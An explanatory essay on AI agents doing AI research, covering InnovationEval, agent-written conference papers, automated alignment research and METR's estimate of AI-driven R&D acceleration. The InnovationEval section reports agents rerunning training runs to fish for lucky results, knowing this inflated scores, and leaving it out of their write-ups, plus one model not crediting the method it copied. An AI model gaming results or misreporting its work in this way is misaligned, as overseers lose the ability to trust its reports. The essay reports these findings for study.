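In autoresearch, every experiment tests whether an edit lowers the loss, and a five-minute training run gives the answer. If a person instead asks an agent whether a chatbot's personality traits can be adjusted one at a time, the agent has to make nearly all the decisions after that. Before it can run anything, it has to choose the traits, the data and a way to measure each trait. If the first experiment finds no effect, either the idea is wrong or the experiment was too small, and no test suite can distinguish the two. The agent also has to decide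 when it has enough evidence and whether the answer is worth reporting.

Until recently, agents could rarely run an experiment from start to finish. *EXP-Bench*, which tested leading agents of 2025 on 461 tasks from 51 AI papers, found that they often got parts of an experiment right but completed only 0.5% of the experiments.

### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had just published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, called InnovationEval.

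The human method, SDPO, comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). It is a method for post-training, the further training of a model that has already learned to predict text. In a common form of post-training, the model attempts programming or mathematics problems and receives a single score for each attempt. An error message might explain what went wrong, but the training doesn't use it. SDPO shows the model that message, then trains it to respond without the message as it would have after reading it.

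GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour is one GPU-hour), a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. Epoch measured each agent's gain over the existing method as a share of SDPO's gain. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that scored 51.5 would achieve 15% of SDPO's gain.

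Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method. Even the legitimate part seemed to copy techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement.

Both agents reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. The agents' reasoning showed that they understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both agents also wrote in detail about mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye point out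 that a person would have to check all such research carefully, which removes part of the benefit of automating it.

Two newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so their runs can't show whether either could have invented the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial copy of SDPO. It didn't name SDPO in its account of the method, although it had searched the starting code for that word. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. The runs do suggest that having the idea isn't enough to match the paper's result, since neither model did. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text.

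The test covers one method, and SDPO is a demanding standard because its inventors published it after it had worked. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched it either. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities on frontier AI research. If those limits applied in Epoch's test, Fable 5's 2% may understate what the underlying model could do. But Fable 5 did improve a training recipe in Prime Intellect's August experiment, where it had the best run.

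### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues ran the most open-ended of these tests. They worked with the researchers behind two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and not yet public. They gave an agent each paper's central question and had it write its own paper on it. The original authors then graded the result as if reviewing for the conference.

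One question was about the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when new data no longer resembles the data a prediction model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model use, further credit for GPUs, and access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. People fixed a bug in the harness, supplied passwords, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite, but did not help with the research. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

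Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the detector paper scored 1. The authors found the early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas, but the agents dropped them after small experiments on hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued in its paper that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

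Each agent could send its draft to a separate copy of the model, which saw only the paper and reviewed it for the conference. In about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over with a new approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

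To check whether the harness was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, using a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. Sol found a real dataset, whereas Opus had relied mostly on artificial changes, but it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It had the opposite budget problem from Opus, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it began to scale up a candidate solution.

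Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. But blind review would have its own problems. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first had accepted. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the successes. The agents could not report failure without writing a paper, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

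Unlike Epoch, the researchers found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught five false results from its helpers. One possible reason is that reviewers judged the work, so the agents had no single score to inflate.

*ResearchGym* (2026) found similar faults in agents, including impatience and overconfidence in weak hypotheses. In one run, however, an agent beat the published solution to a task from a paper that ICML, another leading conference, had selected as a highlight in 2025. Agents can therefore match published research, but the other runs show that they do so unreliably.

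### Where agents beat researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) gave agents ten measurable faults to reduce in small open models. The faults included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed methods, tested them on a benchmark for each fault and tried again. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks.

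The agents' best methods beat the researchers' on these benchmarks. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the "safety gap" and the researchers closed 20%. The agents' methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen, in simulated conversations designed to expose misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These extra tests make it unlikely that the methods were tuned only to the original benchmark.

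The experiment compares a long automated search with only eight hours of work by researchers. That is a fair comparison for a company choosing between researchers and agents, but a poor measure of which has better ideas. The agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas than when they chose their own direction. In LongCLI-Bench, by contrast, human plans more than doubled the success rate. Perhaps a plan matters less when an agent can easily test its own ideas and soon find out which direction works.

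In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier obtained a similar result on one open problem, training a strong model using supervision only from a weaker one. Their agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and outperformed human researchers. As with the ten faults, the agents had a score to improve, in this case the performance of the trained model.

### Choosing between proposals

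An agent without such a score has to decide which ideas deserve an experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability by asking models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

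With only 92 pairs, guessing would often give a score anywhere from 40% to 60%. The best model may therefore have had no ability to tell good proposals from bad, and Astra's result doesn't show that it prefers bad ones. The rerun is still informative because the newer models are much better at programming but showed no sign of being better at choosing proposals.

The filter formula shows roughly how much such judgement helps. Suppose 3% of proposals are good, and a judge accepts 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. The share of good proposals among those accepted is then only 4.4%. A judge who accepts 77% of the good ones and rejects 77% of the bad ones raises it to 9.4%. Even the better judge would send mostly bad ideas to be tested, so people also depend on experiments to find out what works. But the better judge would need about half as many experiments as the weaker one to find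 each good idea, which matters a great deal when an experiment takes a week.

### Progress inside a laboratory

The laboratories' own accounts are more impressive than the public test results. Kirgis and colleagues recount OpenAI's claim in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks, but could not find this contribution in OpenAI's 81-page technical report.

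Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his reasoning. His assumption about concision is also doubtful, because agents' code in SlopCodeBench was more than twice as verbose as human code unless the instructions discouraged verbosity.

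METR staff spent eleven weeks examining such claims from inside Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. METR, which took no payment, interviewed about 15 employees and analysed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

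The public part of the analysis relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved on this scale since October 2025 with how fast they improved between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
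| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR gives at least two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'.

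METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this estimate very uncertain. By that estimate, if progress rose from one unit a year to two, it would have reached 1.2 without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. His argument uses a model in which progress depends on both research labour, human or AI, and the computing power available for experiments:

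progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If computing power for research stayed on its old trend, AI would have to multiply effective labour by about 3.5 to double the rate of progress. If computing power also doubled relative to that trend, doubling labour would be enough, though the extra labour alone would have raised the rate by only 46%. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers have more ideas to test has good reason to buy more computing power. One could reply that AI deserves some credit for that purchase, so part of the dispute is about what counts as AI's contribution.

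Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said this information could help other developers progress faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it says much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

A second review concerned Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and accepted that the true figure might be higher. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers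 it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this threshold has two parts. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already met it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

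None of this evidence measures an unattended loop. Anthropic's researchers chose the projects, allocated the computing power and decided which results to use, and METR compared the whole organisation's output in two periods. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty kinds of task in AI research and development. A company could double its pace by automating some of them while people did the rest, even if no agent could finish a project alone. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate progress on other work.

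The assessment is better evidence about recursive self-improvement in a broad sense, where the company and its models together do the improving. Newer models seem to help the company produce the next ones faster. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But one doubling doesn't show that the gains compound.

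### Explanations for the gap

The three direct tests of agents left them with different amounts to decide:

| Test | What people fixed in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ten faults | The fault and a benchmark for it | The best methods beat those of 28 researchers |
| InnovationEval | The type of method, a baseline and the metric | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain |
| Unpublished papers | The question | Two rejections |

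**Missing measures.** Agents were most successful on tasks where people had already defined a numerical measure of success. The two paper-writing agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and their graders thought the experiments they chose could not provide one. Without such a measure, errors are also harder to notice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work.

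InnovationEval is an awkward case for this explanation, because its agents had a metric and still made little progress.

When experiments are noisy and need a lot of compute, the compute required for each trial is a better explanation. If one post-training run takes 30 GPU-hours, a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours allows 100 runs. If good ideas were as rare as they were in autoresearch, about three of those runs would test something useful, and random variation could hide a small gain. Anthropic's small models presumably allowed many more trials. A limited budget can't explain the rejected papers, however, because the Opus agents left much of theirs unused.

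**Weak research judgement** is the explanation that fits the rejected papers best. The agents had sensible ideas and could run experiments, but they abandoned the ideas too early and then stayed too long with what was left. TASTE supports the same explanation with a different kind of task. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the underlying cause. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an early belief. The agents also had a poor sense of time, perhaps because they learned from human writing how long research takes but can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. Making them continue doesn't seem to be enough, because the loop around GPT-5.6 Sol did that and the paper was still weak.

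The evidence that the agents assess their own work poorly is mixed. In Epoch's test, the agents knew that their reruns would inflate the score but did not report this properly. In the paper-writing test, the reviewing copies of Opus found the main faults but listed them among many minor ones, and the agent gave them all similar weight. The reviewers were also too generous, usually calling a paper a "weak reject" when the experts considered it hopeless. Both papers were bad, so the test could not show whether the model can tell good papers from bad ones.

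**The newest models have had too few public tests.** Part of the gap may already have closed without anyone outside the laboratories knowing. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 all had successors by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. In July, METR (2026) noted that most benchmarks of AI research have no human baseline, or have one that covers only 8 or 40 hours of work, and that their problems are often simpler than those at the frontier.

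The closest public test of the newest models shows little sign of a sudden change. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The tasks were not open-ended machine learning experiments, though, and the models could be better at research than at office work.

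More realistic tests will take a lot of computing power. OpenRSI, a project that plans a public benchmark of agents developing large models, estimates that one run of a sample task will need between 5,815 and 20,864 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, depending on the task. The least demanding task would use almost twice Epoch's budget for one agent. New models also learn about published methods, as GPT-6 Astra did with SDPO, so researchers need a steady supply of unpublished questions.

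A smaller experiment could separate some of these explanations. Agents would work on new, unpublished questions, and an expert could tell them only that their current approach is not good enough and that they should start again. If the agents then produced a good paper, the main ability they had lacked would be recognising a dead end, which a person could do for them in a few minutes. If they settled on another equally weak idea, the expert would also have to contribute ideas.
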